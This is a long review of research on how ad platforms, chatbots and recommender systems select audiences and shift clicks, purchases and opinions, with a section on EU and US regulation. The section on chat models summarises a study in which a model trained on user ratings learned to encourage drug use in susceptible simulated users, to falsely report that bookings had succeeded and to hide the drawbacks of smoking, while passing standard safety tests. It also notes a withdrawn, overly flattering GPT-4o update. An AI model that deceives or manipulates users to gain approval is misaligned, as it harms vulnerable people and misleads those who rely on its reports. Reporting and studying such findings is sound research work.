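### Ads that find their own audience

An advertiser that doesn't target by age, sex or race can still reach a skewed audience, because the platform chooses which eligible users see the ad. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, spent over $8,500 on Facebook ads to measure this. They kept the targeted audience the same and varied the budget or the ad.

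Budget alone shifted the audience from over 55% men for very cheap campaigns to under 45% men for expensive ones. Advertisers compete harder for some users than for others, and campaigns with small budgets lose more of the expensive auctions. The ad's content had a much larger effect. Bodybuilding ads went to audiences over 80% male, and cosmetics ads to audiences over 90% female. Job ads for the lumber industry reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, while those for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female.

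Ali and colleagues also made images more than 98% transparent, so people saw only a white square. Facebook still delivered the ads differently depending on the hidden picture. People could not have reacted to a picture they did not see, so Facebook's software must have classified the image and predicted who would respond. The researchers caution that their results describe their own ads, not the average skew in job or housing ads.

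The person pictured in an ad also affects who sees it. *Measurement and Analysis of Implied Identity in Ad Delivery Optimization* (Kaplan, Gerzon and colleagues, 2022) used computer-generated faces to change a person's apparent age, sex or race while keeping the rest of the picture the same. Facebook delivered ads with adult Black faces to audiences that were 81% Black on average, against 50% for ads with adult white faces. It often showed users people like themselves, but it showed images of young women disproportionately to men aged 55 and over.

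In these cases the system gains by sorting people and does not need to change their preferences. The sorting still affects who learns about a job or sees a misleading offer. Kaplan and colleagues cite press reports that scammers rely on this process to find the people most likely to fall for their scams. A scammer does not need to know which attributes identify these people if the platform's predictions can find them.

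### Ads matched to personality

Psychological targeting selects the audience and also adapts the message to the person. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues tested it in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017), with Facebook campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people. They used Facebook likes as stand-ins for personality and wrote different ads for, say, extraverts and introverts. Ads that matched the audience's personality received up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than ads that did not match or were not personalised.

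Eckles, Gordon and Johnson objected in 2018 that the comparison was not properly randomised. The researchers chose the audiences, but Facebook chose which members of each audience saw which ad. An ad could therefore do better because Facebook showed it to people who were already more likely to buy. Suppose keen shoppers buy 5% of the time and others 1%, whichever ad they see. If keen shoppers make up 30% of the people who see the matched ad and 20% of those who see the other ad, the purchase rates are 2.2% and 1.8%, so the matched ad appears to sell 22% more even though the choice of ad had no effect on what anyone bought.

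In their reply, Matz and colleagues argued that Facebook's optimisation was highly unlikely to explain their results. A general tendency to find better customers for one ad would not explain them, because the extravert and introvert ads each did better with the matching audience. But delivery that adapts to each audience could produce this pattern, and Ali and colleagues found that Facebook matches content to people before they have reacted to it. The campaigns are good evidence that the combination of message, audience and delivery can raise sales, but weaker evidence that a message persuades better because it suits the reader's personality.

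Survey experiments avoid the problem by assigning messages at random. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) used GPT-4 to write political messages for 8,587 people. The messages were persuasive on average, but tailoring them to a reader's attributes produced no statistically significant improvement. Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters when it received its opponent's personal details. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in a study of nearly 77,000 participants, found that personalisation increased a chatbot's persuasiveness much less than additional training or better instructions did. All three studies measured stated opinions, not purchases.

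### Chat models that pick out susceptible users

A chat model can combine selection and tailoring in a single reply because it bases the reply on what the user writes. Some companies have begun to train such models on user approval, such as thumbs-up ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users to test what this training can produce.

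The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by other language models, which gave positive or negative feedback. Training then made replies like those with especially good feedback more likely and replies like those with especially bad feedback less likely. The next round used the updated model.

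In a therapy setting, users described a strong wish to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewarded the model for encouraging them, so it learned to do so. In a booking setting, the tool failed and users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, although the model had almost never shown them before.

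Most people seeking help would probably not reward such advice, so the researchers made only a small minority of the therapy users "gameable". The gameable users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the other users were independent and gave better feedback. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and to give everyone else appropriate advice. The result held when the descriptions contained other cues instead of gullibility.

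Each therapy conversation had only one reply, so training did not reward later changes in the user. The model got approval by identifying users who already rewarded bad advice. A myopic system can therefore target vulnerable people without an incentive to make them more vulnerable.

A third setting did reward changing users' behavior. Simulated users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The researchers programmed those who went ahead to enjoy it and to rate the rest of the conversation more highly, an assumption they call unrealistic. The model's advice could then affect its later reward through the user's decision, so there could be an instrumental control incentive on that decision. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which greatly increased the share of users who went ahead.

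Safety measures were only partly effective:

- Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on safety tests.
- Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. But in the booking setting, the model stopped lying about the booking and instead learned to talk users out of making one.
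- Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between the original model and the one that targeted 2% of users.

When the researchers had the model write private reasoning before each reply, the reasoning mostly justified harmful advice as good for the user, and often treated manipulating users for their supposed benefit as acceptable. This is weak evidence of intention, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches an answer. The difference in how it treated users is better evidence that its behaviour depended on how susceptible they were.

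The same kind of harm emerged in tests with Google's Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. Training over conversations of up to ten steps was unstable and did not make the behaviour much worse. No real users took part, so the results show that this kind of training can teach a model to behave this way, but they don't measure how often deployed chatbots do so.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering to real users. The company reported that it had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this may have weakened the training signal that limited flattery. This supports the claim that user ratings can reward flattery, but the problem affected users generally, and the case does not show that the model picked out a susceptible minority.

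### Advertising in chatbots

A person's conversations can reveal far more about them than their browser does. In October 2025 Meta announced that from December it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the posts and ads they see on its platforms. Someone who chats about hiking might see ads for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about topics such as religion, health or political views to target ads.

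In January 2026, OpenAI announced a test of ads in ChatGPT for adults in the United States on its free and cheapest paid plans. It planned to match ads to the current conversation, label them and place them below the answer. It also promised to keep ads away from topics such as mental health and politics, and said that advertisers would not influence the answers.

If a separate system chooses the ads and the chatbot's training ignores what they earn, the chatbot has no advertising incentive to make a user want boots. If a company trained the chatbot on ad revenue, or chose between versions by revenue, the chatbot's answers could serve that objective by changing the user's interests. The user could not tell from the ad's label how the conversation had prepared them for it.

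### Legal limits on profiling and feeds

The European Union's Digital Services Act restricts which attributes platforms may use. Online platforms may not show ads based on profiling to users whom they know with reasonable certainty to be minors. They also may not target ads at users of any age by profiling that uses sensitive data such as health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. The largest platforms must offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling.

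Proxies for sensitive information make it harder to tell what the ban covers. In 2022 the EU's highest court ruled that data which reveal sensitive information indirectly can count as sensitive under data protection law. A list of visited websites may therefore fall under the ban if a company uses it to infer someone's religion. The ban does not cover ordinary attributes such as an adult's age or browser, although tracking people for ads generally requires their consent. Zuiderveen Borgesius doubted in 2014 that consent offers much protection, because many people agree to any request that appears on a website. Smith and colleagues found that 16 of the 18 main providers sent identifiers without the user's consent from websites that appeared to operate in the EU.

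Enforcement has begun slowly. In 2024 LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers in the EU target people by their membership of LinkedIn groups, after questions from the European Commission and a complaint that this targeting could reveal sensitive data. In October 2025 a Dutch court ordered Meta to let users stay on a feed without profiling once they had chosen it, instead of switching them back to the profiled one. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned other duties, including the duty to keep a public archive of ads. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design, including its highly personalised recommender, broke the Act.

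New York and California passed laws in 2024 that restrict "addictive feeds" for minors unless a parent consents. Both define such feeds broadly as those that select posts using information about the user or the user's device, with exceptions such as posts from accounts the user follows. Both also exempt technical information about the device, so a feed that chose posts only by browser type would not count as addictive. New York's law was to take effect 180 days after the attorney general finalised its rules, which she proposed in September 2025. That month a federal appeals court declined to block California's feed restrictions. California's law requires platforms to check ages from 2027 and until then covers users they actually know to be minors.

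US civil rights law also limits discrimination in housing, job and credit ads. After a lawsuit, Facebook removed age and sex as targeting options for these ads, but its own delivery system still skewed the audience. A 2022 settlement with the Department of Justice therefore required Meta, Facebook's parent company, to adjust the delivery of housing ads. Meta's system compares the people who see an ad with the wider audience eligible for it, then raises or lowers bids to make the two groups more similar.

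Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, ran 36 pairs of identical ads, with Meta's mitigation system switched on for one ad in each pair. In the 18 pairs that measured race, the gap between the actual and eligible audiences was always above 10% without the system and always below 10% with it. With the system on, ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12.02%. In four of six closer comparisons, both groups saw the ad less.

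Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, where it had much less effect. Without the system, an ad for a hair product went to audiences that were 60–65% Black. That share fell to 43–44% when the researchers labelled the ad as housing, but only to 55–60% when they labelled it as a job or credit ad.

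## Do real recommender systems change what people click, watch and buy?

What people watch on a real platform depends on their tastes, what the platform offers and what its algorithm shows them, and the platform's records mix all three. Suppose someone shopping for winter gloves on Amazon clicks on a recommended hat. The visit is recorded as coming from the recommender, but the shopper might otherwise have searched for a hat and reached the same page. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) reports that, by simple counts of such clicks, recommendations account for roughly 10–30% of a site's activity and revenue. These counts probably overstate the true effect, possibly by a lot.

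As with the uplift of an ad, measuring the true effect takes a comparison in which only the algorithm's contribution differs.

### Separating taste, catalogue and algorithm

An A/B test of two rankings compares groups that choose from the same catalogue and have the same tastes on average. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) cites a 2018 study by Ursu that used public Expedia data in which results appeared in random order.

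Outside researchers rarely control a platform's ranking, but they can imitate it. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports experiments with two altered versions of real YouTube recommendations. After each video, one version offered mostly videos from the same political side as that video, and the other offered an equal mix. Participants chose up to five videos in a single session. This design captures how each choice affects the next recommendations, but only within that session.

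Researchers can remove differences in taste by using bots, which are automated test accounts that follow a script. Two bots that have watched the same videos look the same to the recommender, and researchers can then vary what each one does next. But bots have no preferences, so they can show what a system offers, not how a person would respond.

A browser extension is a small program that volunteers add to their web browser. It can hide or reorder parts of a page before they see it, which lets researchers run a randomised experiment on a platform without the company's help. It normally doesn't change what volunteers see in phone apps, and people who agree to install one may not be typical users.

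### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of how far a platform can change its users' behaviour. The name comes from research on "performative" predictions, which influence what they predict. *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives the example of a traffic service, whose performative power is how much it could change traffic patterns by changing the predictions it publishes.

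Let z(u) be the behaviour of user u under the present system, and z_f(u) what that behaviour would be if the platform took some other action f, such as adopting a new ranking. For n users, performative power is

P = sup over f of (1/n) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here dist is a measure of the difference between the two behaviours, the sum runs over all users, and "sup" selects the action that makes the average difference largest. In this invented example, the behaviour is minutes a day spent on political videos:

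| Viewer | Present ranking | Other ranking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 16 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 4 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Average | 15 | 15 | 4 |

If no other available ranking moves people further, P is 4 minutes. Comparing average viewing times would show no effect, because the increases and decreases cancel out. In practice, researchers cannot see both columns for the same person, but they can compare the averages of two random groups. That difference is never larger than P, so it gives a lower bound on P.

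A platform's measured performative power depends on which behaviour and which alternative actions one counts. The platform's objective does not affect the measurement, so a platform can have high performative power without any incentive to use it.

Hardt and colleagues use the measure to distinguish learning, which means predicting users as they are, from steering, which also counts on how the model will change them. Suppose a company has two models with these invented error rates:

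| Model | Error on today's users | Error after the model has been in use |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.18 | 0.17 |

Training on past data favours B. An A/B test that runs long enough for users to change favours A, which is worse at predicting people as they are but makes them more predictable. Hardt and colleagues list A/B testing among the ways a company can steer, which fits the earlier comparison between A/B tests and an outer loop. They prove that a company's performative power limits how much more it can gain by steering than by ordinary learning. In their theoretical model, the ability to personalise increases performative power. Competition reduces it, and two companies with perfectly interchangeable services can be enough to bring it to zero.

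### Moving a search result down one place

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt were the first to measure performative power in practice, using web search. Their example was the European Commission's case against Google. The Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 after finding that it had moved rival price-comparison services down its results while displaying its own in a prominent box. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024.

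The researchers recruited 85 people, personally or by email, to install a Chrome extension called Powermeter. For every search, the extension randomly left the results alone, swapped two of them, or hid ads and shopping boxes. This took about 40 milliseconds, too little time for people to notice. Between September 2023 and January 2024, the extension recorded 56,971 clicks, nearly all of them on Google.

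The top result received 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when the extension moved it to second, about 44% fewer. When the extension moved it to third, its share fell by 27 percentage points, a loss of well over half its clicks. The second result lost 39% of its clicks when it dropped to third.

Ads and boxes had a separate effect, which the researchers measured on the 3.2% of clicks from searches where Google showed a shopping box:

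| Change to the page | Share of clicks lost by the top result |
|---|---|
| Add a shopping box | 23% |
| Add ads and a box | 44% |
| Move the result down one place and add a box | 53% |
| Move the result down one place and add ads and a box | 66% |

Whichever result was in first place got the most clicks on average. But Google's own top choice got more clicks in first place than other results did when the extension moved them there, so relevance mattered too.

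The participants were not a representative sample, but the Commission had reported an effect of similar size in the United Kingdom for a move of two places. This suggests that the finding is not limited to this group.

The extension in this experiment rearranged the page after people had typed their query, so their reason for searching was the same under every arrangement. Their clicks still changed a great deal, which means that rearranging a page can change what people choose without changing what they want. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues suggest that limited time and attention, and trust in the search engine, may explain why the clicks changed.

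The experiment could not have detected a lasting change in users, because its analysis assumes that the arrangement of one page does not affect clicks on later ones. Bottou and colleagues made the same isolation assumption for Bing's ads. The researchers kept their changes small to make this assumption plausible. The Commission had abandoned an experiment on Bing after a week because its changes made the search results noticeably worse.

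### YouTube accounts that follow the recommendations

It is harder to tell whether YouTube leads people towards extreme videos, because the claim is about what happens over many recommendations. Many researchers have used test accounts to study this. According to *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content*, most studies ignored personalisation and followed chains of recommendations from a chosen starting video.

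More recent audits give each bot its own history. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* used 360 new accounts, 60 for each of six political groups, and recorded what YouTube recommended after each video. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* found that TikTok's recommendations to its bots favoured Republican content. To check whether popularity explained the skew, it modelled what the feeds would have contained if recommendations had depended only on measures such as views, likes and shares. Both audits measure what a platform offers, and a skewed feed may have little effect on someone who would have watched the same videos anyway.

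Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, combined bots with the histories of real people. They started from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing Nielsen had recorded between October 2021 and December 2022. They chose 125 histories from the heavier YouTube users, 32 centrist and 93 with heavy far-right viewing. Such far-right histories made up only 1.12% of the full set, so a simple random sample would have contained very few.

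For each history, four bots watched the same first 60 videos. One then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three followed fixed rules. One always picked the top video in the sidebar, one picked a random video from the sidebar, and one picked a random video from the homepage. With repetitions, this produced 1,304 sequences of 120 videos.

On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real person had. The difference was small for centrist users but grew with the amount of far-right content in the person's history. The researchers scored videos by the political leaning of their channel, and the scores had a standard deviation of 0.08. In a regression that accounted for viewing history, the baseline gap between the person and the bot was 0.047 for the homepage, 0.029 for the top sidebar video and 0.016 for a random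 sidebar video. Each additional far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by 0.002 or 0.003. The regression explained only 3–7% of the variation between individual videos.

The researchers also looked at people who had watched several far-right videos in quick succession just before the bots' paths diverged. Earlier work had found that such bursts predict more partisan viewing later. These people then watched more partisan content than the bots with the same history, so the recommender's response to the burst did not seem excessive.

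These results are evidence against the claim that YouTube's current recommendations push heavy viewers of far-right content further than they would go on their own. They apply only to the period since 2019, when YouTube changed its algorithm to reduce borderline content and harmful misinformation. The bots also compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and the researchers could not rule out that YouTube responds differently to viewing at normal speed.

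Hosseinmardi and colleagues call the gap between the person and the bot the user's "preference". This is narrower than what a person wants or values, and it leaves out where the preference came from. Suppose a viewer's next 60 videos average 0.20 on the partisan scale and the bot's average 0.08. The gap is 0.12 whether the viewer came to YouTube with those tastes or acquired them from a year of earlier recommendations. The viewer may also have found many of those 60 videos through recommendations. The experiment compares following the recommender blindly with ordinary use of YouTube, and it has no condition without a recommender.

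A system could also move people in directions other than partisanship. When the researchers scored videos by popularity instead, they found no consistent effect either way. They did not test whether recommendations made viewers more predictable or led them to watch for longer.

### Hiding toxic posts

Hiding insults and hostile comments is one way to test whether the content that keeps users engaged is also in their interests. For *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 users, mostly through ads on Twitter, to install a browser extension that could hide toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. The extension recorded normal use for two weeks, then hid toxic text from a randomly chosen group for six weeks without telling them when it started.

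A machine-learning model predicted the share of human readers who would call each post toxic, and the extension hid everything with a predicted share above 0.3. Beknazar-Yuzbashev (2025) reports in *Essays on Economics of Media* that this removed 7% of posts, comments and replies and reduced the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%.

People then used the platforms less. An index of time spent, posts seen, reactions, ad clicks and other activity fell by 0.054 standard deviations. Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9.2%, and the effects on Twitter and YouTube were weaker overall. People spent some of the lost time on other websites. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also found that users' own posts became less toxic.

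Training a system to raise engagement would therefore reward it for showing toxic posts. The experiment does not show that making users more hostile raises engagement, since the toxic posts may only appeal to a tendency users already have. The change in users' own posts is also ambiguous, because people who see fewer insults have fewer to reply to.

The extension also left people with slightly less to read, which could explain part of the fall in use. The same team therefore ran a survey experiment that varied the toxicity of posts separately from the amount there was to read. It measured whether people clicked to reveal a post and how much they wanted to be paid to transcribe a set of posts, a sign of how unpleasant they found it. The researchers concluded that toxicity arouses curiosity. In his dissertation, Beknazar-Yuzbashev writes that toxic content can raise engagement while lowering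 welfare, though he calls the evidence on welfare mixed.

This is closer to a causal test than the earlier comparison of X's feed with its users' stated values, because the researchers changed what people saw. But it doesn't settle whether a person's click on a hostile post or the higher price they put on having to read it reflects what they want.

### Removing ads and swapping them

The same dissertation describes an advertising experiment with nearly 2,000 American Facebook users. After a six-week baseline, the extension hid almost all Facebook ads from one group and left a control group's feed unchanged. In a third group, it replaced each person's ads with ads aimed at other people. In a fourth group, the control for the third, it replaced each ad with itself, so that both groups had much the same experience apart from the targeting.

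Hiding ads reduced the number people saw by 96% and their clicks on ads by 58%. They looked at about 9% more posts and comments, a result on the edge of statistical significance, and spent about 5% more time on Facebook, which could have been chance. Dividing the change in time by the change in the share of ads gives

0.0524 / −0.8175 = −0.064

At that rate, 10% more ads would reduce time on the site by about 0.6%, so a company that looked only at time spent would have little reason to show fewer. In Google's search experiments, the reason to show fewer ads came from the long-term change in people's willingness to click.

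Badly targeted ads had a slower effect. During the first six weeks, the group shown other people's ads did not clearly use Facebook less. Over 19 weeks, their time on the site fell by 1.7 minutes a day, or 13%, and they looked at 12% fewer posts and comments. Beknazar-Yuzbashev suggests that people gradually revise their opinion of how good the site is. If so, they would be learning about Facebook without changing what they want from it. The amount of money participants would accept to give up social media for four weeks did not change significantly in either experiment.

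The effects on time and posts are uncertain because they are no longer statistically significant under a more conservative method, which accounts for each person behaving similarly from day to day. The experiment also recorded clicks on ads but not purchases, so it cannot show how much targeting adds to sales.

Facebook's software responded to the replacement by selecting ads that were somewhat less closely matched to these users' characteristics. Beknazar-Yuzbashev attributes this to the algorithm quickly adjusting to a change in preferences, which it inferred from users' clicks on different ads. But users clicked on different ads because the extension showed them different ads, so the algorithm may have mistaken a change in the ads available for a change in preferences.

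### Clicks meant for the algorithm

People can also change their behaviour to influence what they see next. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, using a music player they built. They recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike or skip songs. The player chose songs at random, whatever people did.

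Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the system would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. The first group rated 11.7 songs on average and the second 6.4. Participants who were told neither were in between. Average listening time did not differ significantly between the groups.

Separately, the researchers told a random half of participants at the start that they would get personal recommendations at the end. These participants gave 3.8 more likes and dislikes than those who thought the study was about the general public's taste. They also skipped more songs within the first five seconds and spent less time on each one. They seem to have given up some enjoyment during the session to teach the system more about themselves.

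Some of this behaviour may reflect a wish to be helpful, since participants who hear that researchers are watching their likes may take it as a request for more. But participants' comments suggest that it also occurs outside the laboratory. When asked about the platforms they normally use, about 20% clearly described acting strategically, 42% said they did not, and the rest gave unclear answers. One participant liked a song they hated because they wanted to hear similar bands. Others used private browsing so that a single search would not affect their recommendations.

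When the researchers asked people whether they had changed their behaviour between sessions, 60% of those expecting recommendations said yes, as did 41% of those not expecting any. The 60% figure therefore does not measure how many people were trying to train the system.

Companies may misread their users if they take such clicks at face value. Cen and colleagues changed only a few sentences of instructions, and the number of ratings almost doubled. A platform that announced a new ranking rule could see a similar jump and wrongly conclude that people had come to care more about its content.

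Training a feed can also be a burden for the user. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a person who decides deliberately whether to open an item but then impulsively stays too long. The algorithm maximizes only time spent. Suppose a distracting video holds this person for 30 minutes on average and a useful one for 10. If they open both whenever they appear, the algorithm does best by showing the distracting one. Showing the useful one yields more viewing time only if the person opens the distracting one less than a third of the time, because 30 × 1/3 = 10.

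Users who refuse a distracting video give up any enjoyment it would have provided, so refusing is worthwhile only if they give enough weight to later recommendations. In the model, those who plan less far ahead end up behaving as suits the algorithm, although their interests never change. Shirali shows that a button for signalling disinterest, even one that takes a little effort to press, can greatly reduce how far ahead users need to plan. This is a theorem about simplified users, and finding out how many real people plan far enough ahead would take an experiment.

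### When changed behaviour lasts

If a change in behaviour comes only from the menu, it should disappear when the old menu returns. For example, a listener who picks songs at random would choose jazz 80% of the time from a page with eight jazz songs and two folk songs, and 50% of the time from a page with five of each. Months of seeing the first page would not change what this listener chose from the second.

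If people have a habit, past use itself makes present use more likely. Beknazar-Yuzbashev compares his results with those of Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), who reduced people's social media use by 56 minutes a day by paying them $2.50 per hour of reduction. A fall in use during the payments shows that people respond to a price, but to detect a habit, researchers also need to see whether use stays lower after the payments stop. Self-control problems need a different test, such as whether people choose to limit their own future use when they have the chance.

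Even a change that outlasts the experiment may come from the platform, because its recommendations still depend partly on what a person watched earlier. In a second experiment, Hosseinmardi and colleagues trained bots on the histories of 44 heavy viewers of far-right content, then switched them to videos a centrist person had watched. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 centrist videos, but a small share remained on the homepage even after 90. When the bots had watched 120 videos from the far-right history instead of 30, the homepage adjusted more slowly, but the sidebar adjusted about as fast.

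If a person tried to change their viewing in this way, the homepage would keep showing them the kind of videos they were trying to give up. If they went back to those videos, an observer could attribute this to habit when the cause was the recommender's use of their old viewing history. The extension experiments differ on whether platforms adapt. Facebook's software adapted to the replaced ads, but the platforms kept choosing equally toxic posts for people while the extension hid toxic posts from them.

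A cleaner test would show users different feeds for several months and then, as in Google's post-period, show them all the same feed. Any remaining difference in their clicks would come from the users, not the current feed. But we couldn't tell from the clicks whether someone who kept picking chess videos did so out of routine, because they had learned the rules and could now follow a game, or because they had come to care about chess.

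## Do real recommender systems change opinions and preferences?

Researchers can learn little from clicks about why people choose something, so they also ask people how much they like it, what they would pay for it or what they believe. Laboratory experiments that ask these questions provide the most direct evidence about preferences. The larger experiments on social media have mostly measured political opinions.

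### Predicted ratings that influence people's own

Some recommenders show a predicted rating next to each item, such as 4.5 stars out of 5. After people watch or listen to the item, the recommender asks for their own rating and uses it to train later predictions. This method assumes that the displayed prediction does not affect the rating people give.

*Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt, Curley and Zhang, 2013) tested this assumption in three laboratory experiments. In two of them, participants rated television programmes immediately after watching them. A later review by the same team, *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (2022), reports that raising the displayed prediction by one star raised people's own ratings by about 0.35 stars on average. The effect occurred with films, television programmes, songs and jokes,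 both when the predictions were made up and when they were a real recommender's predictions moved up or down.

In another set of experiments, participants could buy songs by naming their own price, from 0 to 99 cents. One extra star in the displayed rating raised the price they offered by almost 20%, even when they had to listen to a sample first.

The experiments show changes in stated preferences and in offers of real money, but they leave open whether people came to like the songs more. People may have treated the prediction as information about quality, or they may have started from the displayed number and adjusted too little, which is called anchoring. Simple copying can't explain the higher offers, because the predictions were in stars and the offers in cents, but a person can offer more for a song without enjoying it more.

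The effect depends on displaying a rating. When Adomavicius and colleagues showed people a list of top recommendations without ratings, they found no discernible effect on how people later rated the items. But average ratings from other customers had about as much influence as personalized predictions. The finding is therefore more relevant to shops and film sites than to social media feeds, which rank posts without showing a predicted rating. The researchers also note that most studies measured the effect immediately, and little research has checked whether it lasts a day, a week or a month.

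Whether a system gains from this influence depends on its objective. Suppose someone would give a programme 3 stars after seeing a prediction of 3, and 3.35 stars after seeing a prediction of 4. The mistaken prediction appears to be off by only 0.65 stars instead of a full star. A system scored on accuracy would still do best to show 3, but one scored on revenue from buyers who name their own price could gain by showing 4, because a person who would have offered 50 cents might offer about 60.

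### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

Academics working with Meta ran several experiments on consenting users in the United States around the 2020 presidential election. In one, Guess and colleagues compared a chronological feed with the usual algorithmic one for three months, with more than 20,000 participants on each of Facebook and Instagram. People given the chronological feed spent less time on both platforms and saw a different mix of political content, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or other political attitudes. In another, Nyhan and colleagues studied 23,377 Facebook users. For some of them, the researchers cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third, and again detected no change in attitudes.

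*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker et al., 2026) cites two more experiments from this period, one that reduced reshared posts and one that removed political ads. Neither detected an effect on political attitudes.

In 2024 Bagchi and colleagues disputed the interpretation of the chronological-feed experiment. Around the election, Meta had made temporary emergency changes to Facebook's ranking to limit false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi and colleagues argued that these changes reduced the misinformation reaching the control group, whose feeds the algorithm still ranked, so readers might wrongly conclude that Facebook's ordinary algorithm shows less misinformation than a chronological feed does. Guess and colleagues published a reply defending their study.

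The emergency changes don't undo the random assignment, so the experiment still fairly compares a chronological feed with the ranking Meta used in those months. But they make it harder to apply the result to Facebook's ranking at other times. The objection is also mainly about what people saw. It gives a reason to doubt that the null result for attitudes would hold under the ordinary algorithm, but no evidence that attitudes would have changed.

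### An imitation of YouTube

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports the experiment mentioned in the previous section, which used two altered versions of YouTube's recommendations. Liu and colleagues built a website that looked like YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage. They recruited 8,883 people for four experiments between 2021 and 2024.

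In the first three experiments, participants watched an opening video and then repeatedly chose the next one from four suggestions. In the slanted version, three of the four suggestions took the same side as the video they had just watched, and in the balanced version two did. The researchers measured participants' opinions about a week before and immediately after, on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

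The slanted suggestions changed what people watched. Compared with balanced suggestions, they raised the share of liberal videos among liberal participants' choices by 6 percentage points and lowered it among conservative participants' choices by 12 points. Opinions about the policies hardly moved, with two clear exceptions, both from the same minimum-wage experiment. The slanted suggestions there made conservatives' answers 0.03 more conservative, and made the answers of moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative.

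These estimates are fairly precise. Among conservatives in the gun-control experiment, for example, the 95% confidence interval extended only to an effect of 0.04. Liu and colleagues calculate that an effect that large would mean the equivalent of 16% of people moving up one step on every five-point question.

The fourth experiment tested the idea that YouTube leads viewers down a "rabbit hole" of increasingly extreme videos. Participants watched a fixed series of videos about the minimum wage that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. The two kinds of series did not have detectably different effects on opinions. But moderates who watched a liberal series ended up with different opinions from those who watched a conservative one, so the survey could detect persuasion.

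Participants spent an average of 23 minutes on the site, which is long for a persuasion experiment but short compared with years of using YouTube. The suggestions also were not based on each person's viewing history. Liu and colleagues say their results cannot rule out slow effects over months or years, or strong effects on a small group of susceptible people.

### Moving hostile posts up or down on X

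*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) changed how much hostility people saw, rather than how many posts came from each political side. Affective polarisation is dislike of people who support the opposing party. Researchers usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate the other party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

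The experiment ran on X in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who installed a browser extension. A language model checked each political post for eight warning signs, including hostility towards the other party and support for political violence. Before the intervention, posts with at least four of these signs made up about 11% of what participants saw. After three days of normal use, the extension spent a week either moving such posts far down the feed or inserting more of them at random positions. Control groups kept their normal feeds.

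People who saw fewer hostile posts felt about two degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more felt about two and a half degrees cooler. An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), compares each change to at least three years of the long-term growth in hostility between American parties. Both confidence intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be much smaller.

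Participants probably did not just give the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since about three-quarters said they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that they had not removed anything. People could still reach the demoted posts if they scrolled far enough.

The final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so the experiment does not show how long the effect lasted. Some of the effect may have faded quickly. In short surveys within the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported less anger and sadness, but Piccardi and colleagues found no significant difference in those emotions in the final survey.

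### Switching X's algorithm on and off

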